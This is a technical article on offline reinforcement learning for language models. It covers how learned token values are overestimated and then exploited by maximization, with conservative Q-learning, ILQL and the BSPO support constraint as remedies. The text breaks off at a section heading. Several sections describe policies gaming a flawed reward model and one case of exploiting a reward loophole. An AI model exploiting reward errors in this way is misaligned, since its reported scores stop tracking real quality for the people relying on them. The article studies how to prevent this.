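# Pessimism and uncertainty penalties against the exploitation of token values in language models

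## How language models learn token values, and why maximizing them finds errors

In reinforcement learning, pessimism means scoring an option by a low estimate of its value when the evidence behind the estimate is thin. One way to do this is an uncertainty penalty, a deduction that grows with doubt about the estimate. Both ideas come from offline reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to make decisions from a fixed set of records and cannot try anything out. Some of its value estimates are too high by accident, and a procedure that looks for high estimates will select these more often than chance would. The same problem arises when a developer steers a language model with learned token values, which estimate how well a text will turn out if a given token (a word or piece of a word) comes next. When estimated value rises as a result but true quality does not, this is usually called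 exploitation.

### Text as a sequence of decisions

*Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues, 2022) describes text generation as a Markov decision process, the standard formalism for sequential choice. The state is the prefix, which is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far. The action is the next token, which is simply added to the prefix. The episode ends when the model writes an end-of-text token or reaches a length limit. The reward usually arrives only then, as a single number for the quality of the whole text, so it doesn't indicate how much each of several hundred tokens contributed.

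The token value Q(h, a) is the expected final reward if token a follows prefix h and some policy, here a language model, writes the rest. The value of the prefix, V(h), is the average of Q(h, a) over next tokens sampled from this policy. The advantage of a token is Q(h, a) − V(h). For example, if the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and the model reaches the correct answer from a half-finished mathematics solution 60 percent of the time, then V is 0.6. A next token that raises the chance to 70 percent has a Q of 0.7 and an advantage of 0.1.

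A token only extends the prefix, so Q(h, a) equals V of the longer prefix, and an estimator of V is enough to rank tokens. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023) uses such an estimator, with V defined for the case where the reference model writes the rest of the text. The reference model is the unsteered language model from which steering starts, usually one fine-tuned on the available data. The advantage averages to zero over the reference model's own choices, so any gain has to come from departing from those choices.

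The estimator is often a value head, a small network on top of a language model. In *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning*, Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues (2022) put two-layer heads for Q and V on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. Their method, ILQL, is the main example of token-level Q-learning from a fixed dataset of text.

### Regression and bootstrapping

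The simplest way to learn values is regression on observed outcomes. Every prefix of a finished text gets that text's reward as its target, and the network minimizes the squared difference. Mudgal and colleagues prove that, if the reference model wrote the texts and regularity conditions hold, this procedure converges to a stationary point of the intended loss, the squared distance to the true V.

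The regression targets are noisy. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) points out that the value of a prefix is an average over its possible continuations, but regression uses the reward of only one. A prefix that leads to a correct answer half the time has a true value of 0.5 but a target of 0 or 1. Long prefixes rarely occur twice in a dataset, so the network has to average across prefixes that it represents as similar.

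In bootstrapping, the training target for a prefix is the network's own current estimate one token later, rather than the observed outcome. The real reward enters only at the end of the text. The bootstrapped variant of Mudgal and colleagues averages the estimates over all possible next tokens, weighted by the reference model's probabilities. Q-learning, the classical algorithm, takes the maximum instead. With reward only at the end and no discounting, its target for Q(h, a) is the highest Q of any token that could follow a.

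The maximum is attractive because it measures what a better writer could have done from the same point, while an average measures what the writers in the data typically went on to do. Snell and colleagues illustrate this with film reviews. Suppose that reviews beginning "The movie was" are mostly positive and those beginning "The movie wasn't" are mostly negative, but the best reviews also begin with "wasn't". Regression on outcomes gives "was" the higher value, while repeated maximization can identify "wasn't" as the start of the best reviews. ILQL uses a softened maximum called expectile regression, which fits V to the Q-values of tokens in the data but weights errors more heavily where Q is above V, so V settles near the upper end of their range.

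The benefit of repeated maximization depends on the task. In the ILQL experiments on Reddit comments, with real upvotes as the training reward, ILQL scored 9.83 out of 10, while a single-step method without repeated maximization scored 6.23. On a question-asking dialogue task, the two methods did equally well under the standard reward, for which the human data were already close to optimal. ILQL scored higher (−5.57 against −5.91) when the reward penalized questions that draw yes-or-no answers, because the human data were then a poor guide.

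### Steering a decoder, training a policy, and the PPO critic

A developer can use token values without changing the language model at all. At each step the decoder adds the advantage, times a multiplier w, to the reference model's log-probability for every token, and then renormalizes:

π(a | h) ∝ π_ref(a | h) · exp( w · (Q(h, a) − V(h)) )

The multiplier w, written β in the ILQL paper, is the guidance strength. At w = 0 the decoder samples from the reference model, and as w grows it approaches always choosing the highest-valued token. With w = 10, an advantage of 0.1 multiplies a token's weight by about 2.7, and an advantage of 0.42 multiplies it by about 67. V(h) is the same for every candidate at a given step and cancels in the renormalization, so using Q in place of the advantage gives the same probabilities. Mudgal and colleagues derive this rule as the exact optimum of an objective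 that rewards advantage and penalizes divergence from the reference model.

The other use of token values is to train a policy by changing the model's weights so that it gives high-valued tokens more probability. The usual actor-critic method does this by gradient ascent on the policy's expected Q-value. Snell and colleagues tried a milder method, in which the model imitates the tokens in the data and gives more weight to those with a higher advantage. On the dialogue task with the yes-or-no penalty, this method scored −5.96, compared with −5.57 for direct steering with the same values, and its results varied far more with the choice of settings.

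In work on human feedback, "value model" usually refers to a different use, the critic in proximal policy optimization (PPO), long the standard algorithm there. The critic is a network trained to predict V, and PPO uses its predictions as a baseline. The model writes a text, the text receives a reward, and the algorithm makes the text's tokens more likely if the reward exceeded the critic's prediction and less likely if it fell short. A baseline that is too high at some prefix is too high for every possible next token, so it doesn't favour one over another, and no step of the algorithm searches the vocabulary for the token with the highest predicted value. The critic also trains on the outcomes of new texts in each round. Practical versions use some bootstrapping, so critic errors do bias the updates, but the algorithm takes no maximum that would select overestimates.

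Developers usually discard the critic after training. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Don't throw away your value model!*, kept it and used it to choose tokens. In the simplest version, the decoder takes the policy's most likely tokens, scores each with the critic and samples according to the scores. On a test of helpful and harmless chat, this lowered the average reward to 0.89, from 1.72 for ordinary sampling from the same policy. A tree search that used the same critic, looked several steps ahead and also used the policy's probabilities reached 1.75. The comparison does not isolate exploitation, because the simple decoder also ignored the policy's probabilities when choosing among its candidates. But it suggests that a critic good enough to serve as a baseline in training can give poor results when maximized one token at a time.

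### What a maximum does to errors

GPT-2 has a vocabulary of roughly 50,000 tokens. Suppose that after some prefix they all have the same true value, 0.5, and that a value head estimates these values with independent, zero-mean Gaussian errors whose standard deviation is 0.1. The estimate for any token chosen in advance is right on average, but a greedy decoder chooses the token with the highest estimate. The largest of 50,000 Gaussian draws is on average about 4.2 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen token's estimated value is about 0.92, which overstates its true value by 0.42.

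The overestimate grows slowly with the size of the vocabulary, from 1.5 standard deviations with ten candidates to 2.5 with a hundred, whereas doubling the errors doubles it. The errors can also make the decoder choose a worse token. If one token is truly better than all the others by 0.3, its estimate will be around 0.8, but the highest estimate among the rest will be about 0.92, and the greedy decoder will miss the better token almost nine times in ten.

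Estimation errors are less likely to change the choice of token after real prefixes than in this example, because most tokens are plainly wrong and have much lower values, but errors on tokens that the training data never showed may be much larger than 0.1. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem with a different kind of advantage estimate, the log-ratio of a token's probability after preference tuning to its probability before. The paper reports that choosing the token with the highest log-ratio, without further limits, typically produces degenerate text. If the original model gave a token a tiny probability, a tiny absolute increase can produce an enormous ratio, while the ordinary words that hold a sentence together were likely both before and after tuning, so their log-ratios are near zero. The method therefore considers only tokens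 with at least a tenth of the probability of the tuned model's most likely token. With this filter, human raters preferred the output to greedy decoding from the tuned model in 58.7 percent of comparisons, so the estimate did carry information about quality among plausible tokens.

Thrun and Schwartz explained overestimation in 1993 using Jensen's inequality, according to *Adapting Double Q-Learning for Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2023). The expected maximum of noisy estimates is at least as large as the maximum of the true values, even when the noise averages zero. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) also shows that the maximum can be too high even when the training samples match the true values exactly, because the fitted function is too inflexible to match those values everywhere. Cleaner reward labels alone would therefore not eliminate overestimation.

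Q-learning puts the maximum inside the training target, so the overestimates accumulate. At the last step of the text, the greedy estimate is 0.42 too high, and it becomes the target one token earlier. The network fits that target with new errors of its own, the next maximum again favours overestimates, and the excess grows to about 0.84. If every step added a new error of the same size, the estimate would be about 4.2 too high after ten steps, although no text can earn more than 1. Real networks reuse the same weights at every step, so their errors are not new each time and the total will differ, but the estimate will still be too high. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) attributes the bias to using one set of estimates both to select the best action and to supply its value, and describes the older remedy of using separate value functions for the two jobs, which reduces the bias. A target that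 averages over the reference model's choices mostly avoids the problem because independent errors tend to cancel, but averaging does not remove systematic errors.

Using more steps of observed reward also helps in principle. *Beyond Token-Level Policy Gradients for Complex Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) shows that when a target uses K observed steps before it bootstraps, the error of the final estimate is multiplied by γ^K, where γ is the discount factor on later rewards. If γ is below 1, this weight shrinks quickly as K grows. But many text methods do not discount, so the weight stays at 1 until the observed steps reach the end of the text, at which point the method becomes regression on outcomes.

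### Why a fixed dataset makes it worse

In ordinary reinforcement learning, trying an overvalued action tends to correct these errors, because the reward is lower than predicted and the estimate comes down. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, explain that this correction never happens with a fixed dataset. The policy moves toward actions whose values are too high, those values enter the next round of targets, and the errors accumulate. They reproduce an experiment on simulated locomotion in which performance first improved and then fell sharply with further training. Larger datasets did not generally prevent the fall, so they distinguish it from ordinary overfitting.

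After a long prefix, the dataset usually contains only one next token, so with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the value head has to estimate the values of the other 49,999 by generalization. Snell and colleagues warn that a fine-tuned reference model still gives non-zero probability to extremely unlikely tokens, for which the learned values may be wrong. High guidance strength can then make such a token likely to be sampled, and every later prefix in that text is also missing from the data. Unlike a hospital with old treatment records, developers of language models can get around this sparsity by sampling new text and scoring it, if they have a reward model or an answer checker.

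How much harm the errors do depends on optimization strength, which is how hard the procedure maximizes the learned value. Three common measures of it are the guidance strength w, the number of candidates from which a decoder picks the best, and the length of policy training. In the example of 50,000 equally good tokens, the true gain is always zero. If the reference model also gives the tokens equal probability, the apparent gain per step is about 0.1 at w = 10 and about 0.2 at w = 20, and it approaches the greedy limit of 0.42 as w grows.

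Mudgal and colleagues compare methods that have different tuning parameters by plotting reward against the KL divergence from the reference model, which measures in nats how far steering has moved the distribution. Choosing the best of K complete texts gives a divergence of at most log K − (K − 1)/K, which is 1.4 nats for ten candidates and 5.9 for a thousand. Mudgal and colleagues report only divergences below 10 because policies beyond that point show significant signs of overfitting. Steering on pure noise at w = 10 would add half a nat per token and reach that limit after twenty tokens.

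Researchers have proposed four ways to reduce the exploitation of errors in token values. Conservative penalties lower the learned values of tokens that are absent from the data. Constraints to a reference model leave the values unchanged but limit how far the steered policy can shift toward high-value tokens. Uncertainty penalties subtract more from a token's value when the estimate is less reliable, which developers often measure by how much several value heads disagree. Other researchers argue that pessimism is the wrong remedy and that developers should explore and collect better value data, so that there is less error to exploit.

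## Lowering the learned value of tokens absent from the data

The most direct way to keep a decoder from exploiting overestimated values is to train the value head to assign low values to tokens absent from the data. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) introduced the standard method, conservative Q-learning (CQL), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. Snell and colleagues later included the CQL penalty in ILQL.

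### The case for correcting the values themselves

The alternative is to leave the values uncorrected and keep the policy away from actions whose values are wrong. Kumar and colleagues tested this approach on recordings of an expert controller for a simulated hopping robot. During training, they compared the highest Q-value among randomly drawn actions with the Q-value of the action in the data. Under BEAR, which keeps the policy near the data but does not correct the values, the highest Q-value among the random actions stayed above that of the expert's action. The gap kept growing, and the policy eventually got worse. Under CQL, the expert's actions generally had the higher values, and the policy did not get worse. With more varied recordings, BEAR's gap was smaller and its performance fluctuated without collapsing. Text datasets are more like the expert recordings, because a long prefix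 usually has only one recorded continuation.

"Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning" also compares the return each method predicted for its policy with the return the policy actually earned. On three hopper datasets, CQL's predictions were too low by 7 to 43 points. BEAR's were too high on all three, by 4 points on one and about 1,400 on another.

The Atari tests are the closest to token choice because the player picks from a fixed list of joystick moves. When trained on 1 percent of another agent's recorded play, CQL scored 14,012 on Q*bert, while the better of two methods without a penalty scored 384. With 10 percent of the recordings, the Q*bert scores were 13,856 and 8,624, and CQL fell slightly behind on two of the five games. So the penalty seems to matter most when data are scarce. But an Atari game offers at most 18 moves, compared with about 50,000 tokens in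 GPT-2's vocabulary.

When a method bootstraps, lowering the value of a bad token also lowers the training targets of the tokens before it, so the correction spreads back through the text. A filter applied only during decoding cannot correct the overestimates that have already entered those targets. Kumar and colleagues also see an advantage in CQL needing no separate model of the policy that produced the data. This matters less for text, because developers already have a fine-tuned language model, which is a good model of the data.

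### From the penalty to cross-entropy

For a prefix h followed by token a in the data, the squared error of ordinary Q-learning involves only Q(h, a) and not the values of the other tokens. CQL adds a term that lowers the average Q-value under some distribution μ over the vocabulary and raises the Q-value of the data token:

α · ( Σ μ(a′) Q(h, a′) − Q(h, a) )

The weight α sets how strong the penalty is. The choice of μ decides which tokens it lowers. Kumar and colleagues choose the μ that makes the average Q-value as high as possible, because a maximizer would go for the same tokens, and they add a bonus for entropy so that μ doesn't put all its weight on a single token. The solution is the softmax of the Q-values, μ(a′) = exp Q(h, a′) / Z, where Z is the sum of exp Q(h, a′) over the vocabulary. The entropy of this distribution equals log Z minus the average Q-value. Adding the entropy to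 the average therefore leaves only log Z, and the penalty becomes:

α · ( log Σ exp Q(h, a′) − Q(h, a) )

The expression in brackets is the negative logarithm of the probability that the softmax gives to the data token. This is the cross-entropy loss used to train language models to predict the next token, with Q-values in place of the model's usual scores. Snell and colleagues point out that when the actions are tokens, the penalty takes no more computation than a standard language-modeling loss, because the Q head already outputs a value for every token in the vocabulary. A robot's actions are continuous, so Kumar and colleagues had to estimate the sum by sampling. On a 24-joint robotic hand, the estimate was so noisy that a different variant often did better.

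For example, suppose a vocabulary has three tokens. The data token has a Q-value of 1, and two unseen tokens have Q-values of 2 and 0. The softmax gives them probabilities of 0.245, 0.665 and 0.090. The derivative of the penalty with respect to each Q-value is α times the token's softmax probability, minus α for the data token. Gradient descent moves against the derivative, so a training step raises the data token's Q-value in proportion to 0.755α and lowers those of the unseen tokens in proportion to 0.665α and 0.090α. The penalty therefore lowers the overvalued token about seven times as much as the other unseen token, which a decoder is unlikely to choose anyway.

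*Task-Space Imitation Guidance for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts the softmax form with a linear one, which averages the Q-values of sampled actions and lowers them all equally. With uniform sampling, the linear form would lower both unseen tokens by 0.333α, whatever their values. The paper finds the softmax form better controlled in practice because it concentrates on the high-valued candidates.

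With a full vocabulary of 50,000 tokens that start with equal Q-values, the first step raises the data token by nearly α and lowers each unseen token by only α/50,000. The data token reaches half of the softmax probability only when the unseen tokens' Q-values are about 10.8 below its own. If rewards run from 0 to 1, an unseen token then has a Q-value near −10, far below any reward a text could receive. The squared error doesn't prevent this drop, because it applies only to tokens in the data. A network that shares weights across tokens and prefixes will not follow these numbers exactly, but the Q-value of an unseen token no longer estimates reward and instead partly measures how unlikely the token is.

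The softmax also depends on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by ten changes which tokens the penalty lowers, so a value of α that suits one task may not suit another. Snell and colleagues set α by hand to 1.0 for dialogue, 0.25 for Reddit comments and 0.0001 for the word game Wordle.

### What the lower bound assumes

CQL is known for its guarantee that the learned values do not exceed the true ones. Kumar and colleagues prove several versions, but the strongest does not apply to the penalty people use. It covers a loss that lowers Q-values under μ without raising the value of the data token. With a large enough α, this loss puts every learned Q-value below the true one, provided μ stays on actions that occur in the data. The loss is needlessly pessimistic. On the hopper datasets, it underestimated the policy's return by 23 to 157 points, compared with 7 to 43 for the softmax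 form with the data term.

Raising the data token's value tightens the bound, but the guarantee then holds only for the average Q-value over the policy's choices, not for each action. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also stresses this limit. Actions that are common in the data can even be overestimated, because the penalty raises their values. A decoder compares individual tokens, so a bound on the average doesn't rule out an overestimate for the token it picks.

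The proofs also assume that every action occurs at every state in the data. The weight α must be large enough to outweigh sampling error, and the required value falls with the square root of the number of observations. For the softmax form, the next policy must stay close to the softmax of the current Q-values, which Kumar and colleagues ensure in practice by training the policy slowly. They prove the main results for tables with a separate entry for each state and action, and extend the bound on the average to linear functions and a restricted class of neural networks. They leave a rigorous analysis of deep networks to future work.

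Language data violate the frequency assumption at almost every prefix, because 49,999 of the 50,000 tokens have a count of zero. A greedy decoder is also far from the softmax of its Q-values. In the three-token example, it always picks the token valued at 2, while the softmax gives that token a probability of 0.665. The theorem is therefore a reason to expect the penalty to help, but its guarantee does not cover the token values of any language model that decodes greedily.

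Another result is more relevant to decoding. For a large enough α, CQL makes the learned gap between the average value of actions in the data and the average value of the actions it penalizes larger than the true gap. If an error has made unseen tokens look better than the data token, a strong enough penalty will reverse the order, but it will also do so when an unseen token really is better.

### How ILQL trains its value heads

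ILQL uses the same penalty, but it already removes unseen tokens from the training targets by other means. Training uses three copies of GPT-2 small. The first is the reference model, which Snell and colleagues fine-tuned on the data in the usual way. The second, the value network, carries the value heads. The third is a target network, which moves 0.5 percent of the way toward the value network at each update. The training targets come from this slower copy, so they do not jump every time the value network changes.

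The V head learns by expectile regression on the tokens in the data. Its loss for one token is

|τ − 1(Q < V)| · (Q − V)²

where 1(Q < V) equals 1 if Q is below V and 0 otherwise, and Q comes from the target network (the lower of its two Q heads). At τ = 0.7, an error counts 0.7 if Q is above V and 0.3 if it is below. Suppose that half of the continuations from some kind of prefix have a Q-value of 1 and the other half have 0. The loss is smallest when V equals τ, so V settles at 0.7 for τ = 0.7 and at 0.9 for τ = 0.9. At τ = 0.5 it is the ordinary average, and the method reduces to the single-step baseline from the previous section.

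The Q heads then learn by regression on a bootstrapped target, which is the immediate reward plus γ times V of the next prefix, with γ = 0.99. The squared error against such a target is called the Bellman loss. V depends only on the Q-values of tokens in the data, so no target contains the value of an unseen token. This prevents the overestimates that accumulate when the target uses a maximum over the whole vocabulary.

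Unseen tokens matter at decoding time because the decoder uses Q-values for the entire vocabulary. Snell and colleagues add the cross-entropy penalty to lower the values of these tokens, and describe it as a fix for the decoder's calibration. They also tried cutting off the reference model's least likely tokens, or sharpening its distribution with a lower temperature. These changes often worked as well, but Snell and colleagues preferred the penalty because it needed less tuning at decoding time.

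### Scores at different penalty weights

Snell and colleagues published results for two other methods across a range of α values on their question-asking task with the yes-or-no penalty. The questioner loses one point for each turn in which a simulator still can't pick out the hidden image well enough, and two points whenever the answer is exactly "yes" or "no", so scores closer to zero are better. Per-token CQL uses ILQL's network and penalty but puts the maximum over the whole vocabulary back into the training target. CHAI chooses between whole utterances. The table gives the best score each method reached at each weight.

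| Penalty weight α | Per-token CQL | CHAI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −10.08 | −5.62 |
| 1 | −7.32 | −5.57 |
| 10 | −11.76 | −8.24 |

Plain fine-tuning on the data scored −10.85. Per-token CQL was barely better than this with a weight of 0.1, and worse with a weight of 10. At a weight of 10, Snell and colleagues decoded from the Q-values in four ways, from moderate guidance of the reference model to using the Q-values alone, and the scores all lay between −11.84 and −11.76. The scores may have been low, and varied so little, because the penalty had turned the Q-values into a near-copy of the reference model's own preferences.

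ILQL scored −5.57 with α = 1. Per-token CQL, with the same penalty at the same weight, scored 1.75 points lower, mainly because of its training target. The single-step baseline also kept the penalty but used an average in its target, and it scored −5.91. On this task, averaging over the writers' choices worked better than maximizing over the vocabulary and relying on the penalty to limit overestimates. This suggests that the penalty does not fully replace careful targets, although the result comes from one small model and one task.

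Some of the gain could have come from a loophole in the reward, which does not penalize answers such as "I can't tell". Snell and colleagues therefore scored the same ILQL model on a stricter reward that does. It scored −8.24, against −15.16 for fine-tuning and −6.57 for an ILQL model trained on the stricter reward, so most of the gain remained. A penalty on unseen tokens could not have closed the loophole, because a value head that predicts a faulty reward perfectly has no overestimates to correct.

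Snell and colleagues also report that the standard deviation of scores across settings was 1.98 for per-token CQL and 0.46 for ILQL, which they take as evidence that ILQL is more stable. The setup of the comparison favours ILQL, because the CQL runs covered a hundredfold range of α as well as different guidance strengths, while the ILQL runs kept α at 1 and varied τ and the guidance strength. Snell and colleagues say that α is not very critical for ILQL, but they published no sweep of α to support this.

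CHAI tied with ILQL at −5.57. Verma, Fu and colleagues (2022) designed it to haggle as the seller over Craigslist advertisements. A fine-tuned GPT-2 proposes five replies and a separate rule proposes five prices. A critic scores all 25 combinations, and the program samples one according to the scores. The critic's training targets also take their maximum over replies the language model proposed, so they avoid arbitrary strings of words. One version of CHAI also adds the CQL penalty, and Snell and colleagues reimplemented that version for their own task.

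CHAI's performance hardly dropped when α fell from 1 to 0.1, while per-token CQL lost almost three points, probably because CHAI chooses only among proposed replies. When a fluent language model has written every candidate, the critic's values for implausible text matter much less. Setting α to 10 still reduced CHAI's performance, presumably because the penalty then lowered the values of good replies as well.

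This protection takes extra time. There are far too many possible utterances to sum over, so Snell and colleagues generated five alternative replies for every reply in the data before training, which took more than 30 hours on one graphics processor. CHAI then needed about 12 seconds per dialogue, compared with 5 for ILQL.

### Good tokens that are rare

The main objection to the conservative penalty is that it responds to how often a token occurs and ignores whether the token's value is wrong. This follows from the solution that Kumar and colleagues derive for a table of values. If f(a) is the frequency of token a after the prefix and μ(a) is its probability under the penalized distribution, each round of training gives

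Q(h, a) = target − α · ( μ(a) / f(a) − 1 )

Nothing in the deduction measures the error in the target. Suppose that a prefix occurs many times in the data, that writers chose token A 99 percent of the time and token B 1 percent, and that these are the only two tokens. A has a true value of 0.5, B has a true value of 0.9, and the targets are exactly right. Without a penalty, the value head would correctly prefer B. Solving the equation with the softmax for μ gives the following learned values:

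| α | Q of common token A | Q of rare token B | Softmax probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 60% |
| 0.001 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 58% |
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 48% |
| 0.1 | 0.52 | −0.92 | 19% |
| 1 | 0.53 | −2.54 | 4% |

Even a weight of 0.01 ranks the better token second. As α grows, the softmax probability of B approaches its frequency in the data, 1 percent, and the Q head comes to imitate the writers. The penalty doesn't depend on whether B's target of 0.9 is correct. If that target were a mistake and the true value were 0.1, the solution would be the same, but the penalty would have prevented a serious error.

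Kumar and colleagues also prove a result that puts the objection in terms of policies. When the penalty applies to the policy's own choices, the best policy under CQL's values is the one that maximizes estimated return minus a multiple of its distance from the data. The distance at each prefix is

Σ ( π(a) − f(a) )² / f(a)

where π(a) is the policy's probability for token a. Dividing by f(a) makes extra probability on a rare token very expensive. Correcting the values is therefore less different from constraining the policy than it first appears, and a developer who chooses CQL has also chosen a constraint that is especially hard on rare tokens.

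The harm from lowering a rare token's value depends on why the token is rare. Most tokens that writers never use after a given prefix are wrong there, and lowering their values does no harm. The harm occurs mostly where the writers' choices were a poor guide to the reward. In the dialogue task with the yes-or-no penalty, for example, repeated maximization should find the better openings that people used less often, but a heavy penalty on rare tokens rules those openings out.

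ILQL combines a small penalty with the reference model's probabilities. In early experiments, Snell and colleagues had to tune the penalty weight α carefully when they decoded from the penalized Q-values alone. When they combined the Q-values with the reference model, an arbitrary small α below 1 typically worked well. The reference model already keeps out implausible tokens by giving them low probability, so the penalty only has to handle the largest errors and can leave most of the ranking among plausible tokens intact.

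The Wordle results support this explanation. With α at 0.0001, the Q-values alone scored −6.00 at every setting of τ, so the program never found the word in six guesses. Combined with the reference model, they scored −2.13, better than fine-tuning at −2.61. With such a weak penalty, the Q head evidently had not learned which letter sequences were sensible, but its values still helped to choose among the sequences that the reference model proposed.

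The dialogue results fit the explanation less well. ILQL got its best score, −5.57, by choosing the token with the highest Q-value at each step, without the reference model, and with a weight of 1 on the cross-entropy term. At this weight, the term was apparently strong enough for the Q head to learn fluent language, and enough of the reward signal remained for this method to outscore every weaker form of guidance that Snell and colleagues tried. A weight of 1 is also small relative to the scores on this task, which run from about −5 to −11, so it may have distorted the ranking less than it would with rewards between 0 and 1.

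In *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Oh (2026) try to make CQL less pessimistic by replacing its one-step training target with one that uses several recorded steps. This draws the estimates toward the value of the policy that produced the data, which limits overestimation without a heavier penalty. They prove that the resulting policy does at least as well as the one that produced the data, and report consistent gains over one-step methods on D4RL, the set of simulated control tasks that includes the hopper datasets. The idea would carry over to text, where whole recorded continuations are always available, but the method could still undervalue a particular rare token because the guarantee covers only the policy's overall performance.

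*Conservative Query and Adaptive Regularization for Offline RL Under Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) addresses the objection more directly. It adds an uncertainty estimate to CQL and uses it to adapt the strength of the regularization, so the penalty can be weaker for some rare actions than for others. In the example above, this would help if the estimate could distinguish a rare token whose learned value is well supported from one whose value is a guess. That distinction is hard to learn from the same data, with only one occurrence in a hundred and often none.

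## Penalizing only what the training data do not support

The conservative penalty lowers the values of rarer tokens more, so it also changes the ranking among tokens that do occur in the data. A support threshold keeps the learned values of supported tokens, meaning those that the data make reasonably likely after a prefix, and gives all other tokens a very low value. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Offline RL with No OOD Actions*, describe the strict form of this rule as a zero-forcing support constraint ("OOD" stands for out-of-distribution, or unlike the training data). If the policy behind the data never takes an action in some state, the learned policy must give that action zero probability.

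A long prefix usually occurs only once in the training data, so counting is not enough to identify the tokens that the data support after it. A language model trained on the data can instead estimate how probable each token is. This approach depends on high-probability tokens also having reliable values.

### How BSPO decides which tokens are supported

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies a support threshold to PPO training from human feedback, where a reward model scores each finished response. The reward model learns from pairs of responses with one marked as better, and its scores are less reliable for responses unlike those pairs. The paper therefore defines support by the reward model's training data rather than by the reference model.

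Their method, Behavior-Supported Policy Optimization (BSPO), needs a next-token model of that data. Developers usually build a reward model by replacing a language model's output layer with one that outputs a score. Dai and colleagues keep both layers in one network, called ScoreLM. One loss trains the network to score the preferred response higher than the other. A second loss, with a weight of 0.01, is the usual next-token loss on the same data. ScoreLM predicted preferences about as well as a standard reward model, and the extra layer adds almost no computation to PPO.

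A token is supported if ScoreLM gives it a probability above a threshold ε. The theory sets ε to zero, but a softmax never outputs exactly zero, so the main experiments use 0.0001. BSPO then changes the bootstrapped training target. If f(a | h) is ScoreLM's probability for token a after prefix h, and h′ is the prefix with a added, the rule is:

Q(h, a) = r + γ · (average of Q(h′, a′) over the policy's choices), if f(a | h) > ε

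Q(h, a) = Q_min, otherwise

The first line is the ordinary target for the current policy. Q_min must be no higher than the lowest value any text can have. Dai and colleagues used −15 where the lowest reward was −10, and the training curves were similar for settings from −10 to −25.

The penalty can still lower the values of supported tokens indirectly. Suppose that after some prefix the policy chooses supported tokens worth 1 in 99 percent of cases and an unsupported token, valued at Q_min = −15, in the remaining 1 percent. The average is then 0.84, so the value of the supported token that led to this prefix falls by 0.16. This loss disappears only once the policy stops choosing unsupported tokens.

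In practice, BSPO applies the rule to PPO's critic. The low values affect the policy only through bootstrapping, which PPO controls with a parameter λ. At λ = 1, a token's advantage depends on the observed rewards and the baseline, and the critic's prediction for the next prefix cancels out. At λ = 0.95, a common setting, lowering that prediction by 15 points reduces the preceding token's advantage by about 0.75. The penalty on a single unsupported token is therefore much smaller than Q_min suggests.

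### What the convergence proof assumes

Dai and colleagues prove that their method improves the policy at every step until it reaches the best policy that uses only supported tokens. The proof assumes exact values for every prefix and token, exact knowledge of which tokens are supported, and a discount factor below 1. It also assumes that each step moves the policy entirely to the highest-valued token. PPO instead makes small, clipped changes based on a neural network's estimates, so the guarantee applies to an idealized version of the algorithm.

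The proof also treats the reward model's scores as the true rewards, so "best" means the highest score. The policy could therefore converge to a supported response that the reward model overrates. Maximizing within the support can also work poorly in practice. In robotics research, expectile regression on recorded actions gives the best policy in theory when τ is close to 1, but Xu and colleagues point out that a larger τ can give worse results in practice. They interpret τ as controlling the strength of an implicit constraint to the data. Errors in the values of recorded actions could also contribute, because an upper expectile favours overestimates just as a maximum does.

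### BSPO against KL penalties and ensembles

Human ratings throughout training would be too expensive, so Dai and colleagues replaced people with a larger "gold" reward model. They trained it from Llama 3 8B on 57,000 preference pairs and used it to relabel 30,000 examples. They then used these labels to train three smaller reward models with 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. They trained the policy, Alpaca-7B, for three epochs on the scores of one small reward model at a time, and used the gold model to measure whether its responses really improved.

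With all three small reward models, BSPO's gold reward rose throughout training and ended higher than that of any other method. Plain PPO, with no KL penalty, kept raising the small reward model's score while the gold reward fell. Runs with KL penalties of various strengths raised the gold reward reliably only near the starting model, while BSPO kept raising it at larger divergences. Dai and colleagues also tried two ensembles of four reward models, one using the lowest score and the other subtracting a penalty for disagreement. Most of the alternatives, including the ensembles, still led to over-optimization.

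With the older methods, the number of unsupported tokens per response rose sharply as over-optimization began, while under BSPO it stayed low. This fits the proposed explanation, but nothing in the older methods discouraged unsupported tokens, so they would probably have produced more of them even if the explanation were wrong.

The gold model is only partly independent. It labelled the small models' training data, so these models could learn the labels poorly but could not be misled by wrong ones. When Dai and colleagues added 15 percent label noise, every method scored lower, but BSPO still avoided the decline. The gold model is also a learned reward model and may be unreliable on the same unfamiliar text that BSPO avoids.

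In another experiment, Dai and colleagues used a reward model trained directly on the original preference data, with GPT-4o as the judge. They compared saved versions of each policy and converted the win rates into Elo ratings. The starting model had a rating of 1178.

| Method | After 79 steps | After 158 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 1182 | 1164 |
| Lowest score in an ensemble | 1202 | 1195 |
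| BSPO | 1225 | 1254 |

The final BSPO policy won 61.5 percent of comparisons against the starting model and 56.8 percent against the final ensemble policy. These win rates are better evidence than the gold reward because GPT-4o did not produce the small models' labels. But the experiment did not compare BSPO with a KL penalty. BSPO was also still improving when training stopped, so the experiment doesn't show how it would behave in a much longer run.

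BSPO did well over a fairly wide range of thresholds (ε of 0.0001, 0.00001 and 0.000001), but improved more slowly at 0.001 and 0.0000001. Dai and colleagues suggest that the highest threshold wrongly penalizes acceptable tokens and the lowest fails to penalize some that the reward model can't score reliably.

### Q-SFT: values multiplied by data probabilities

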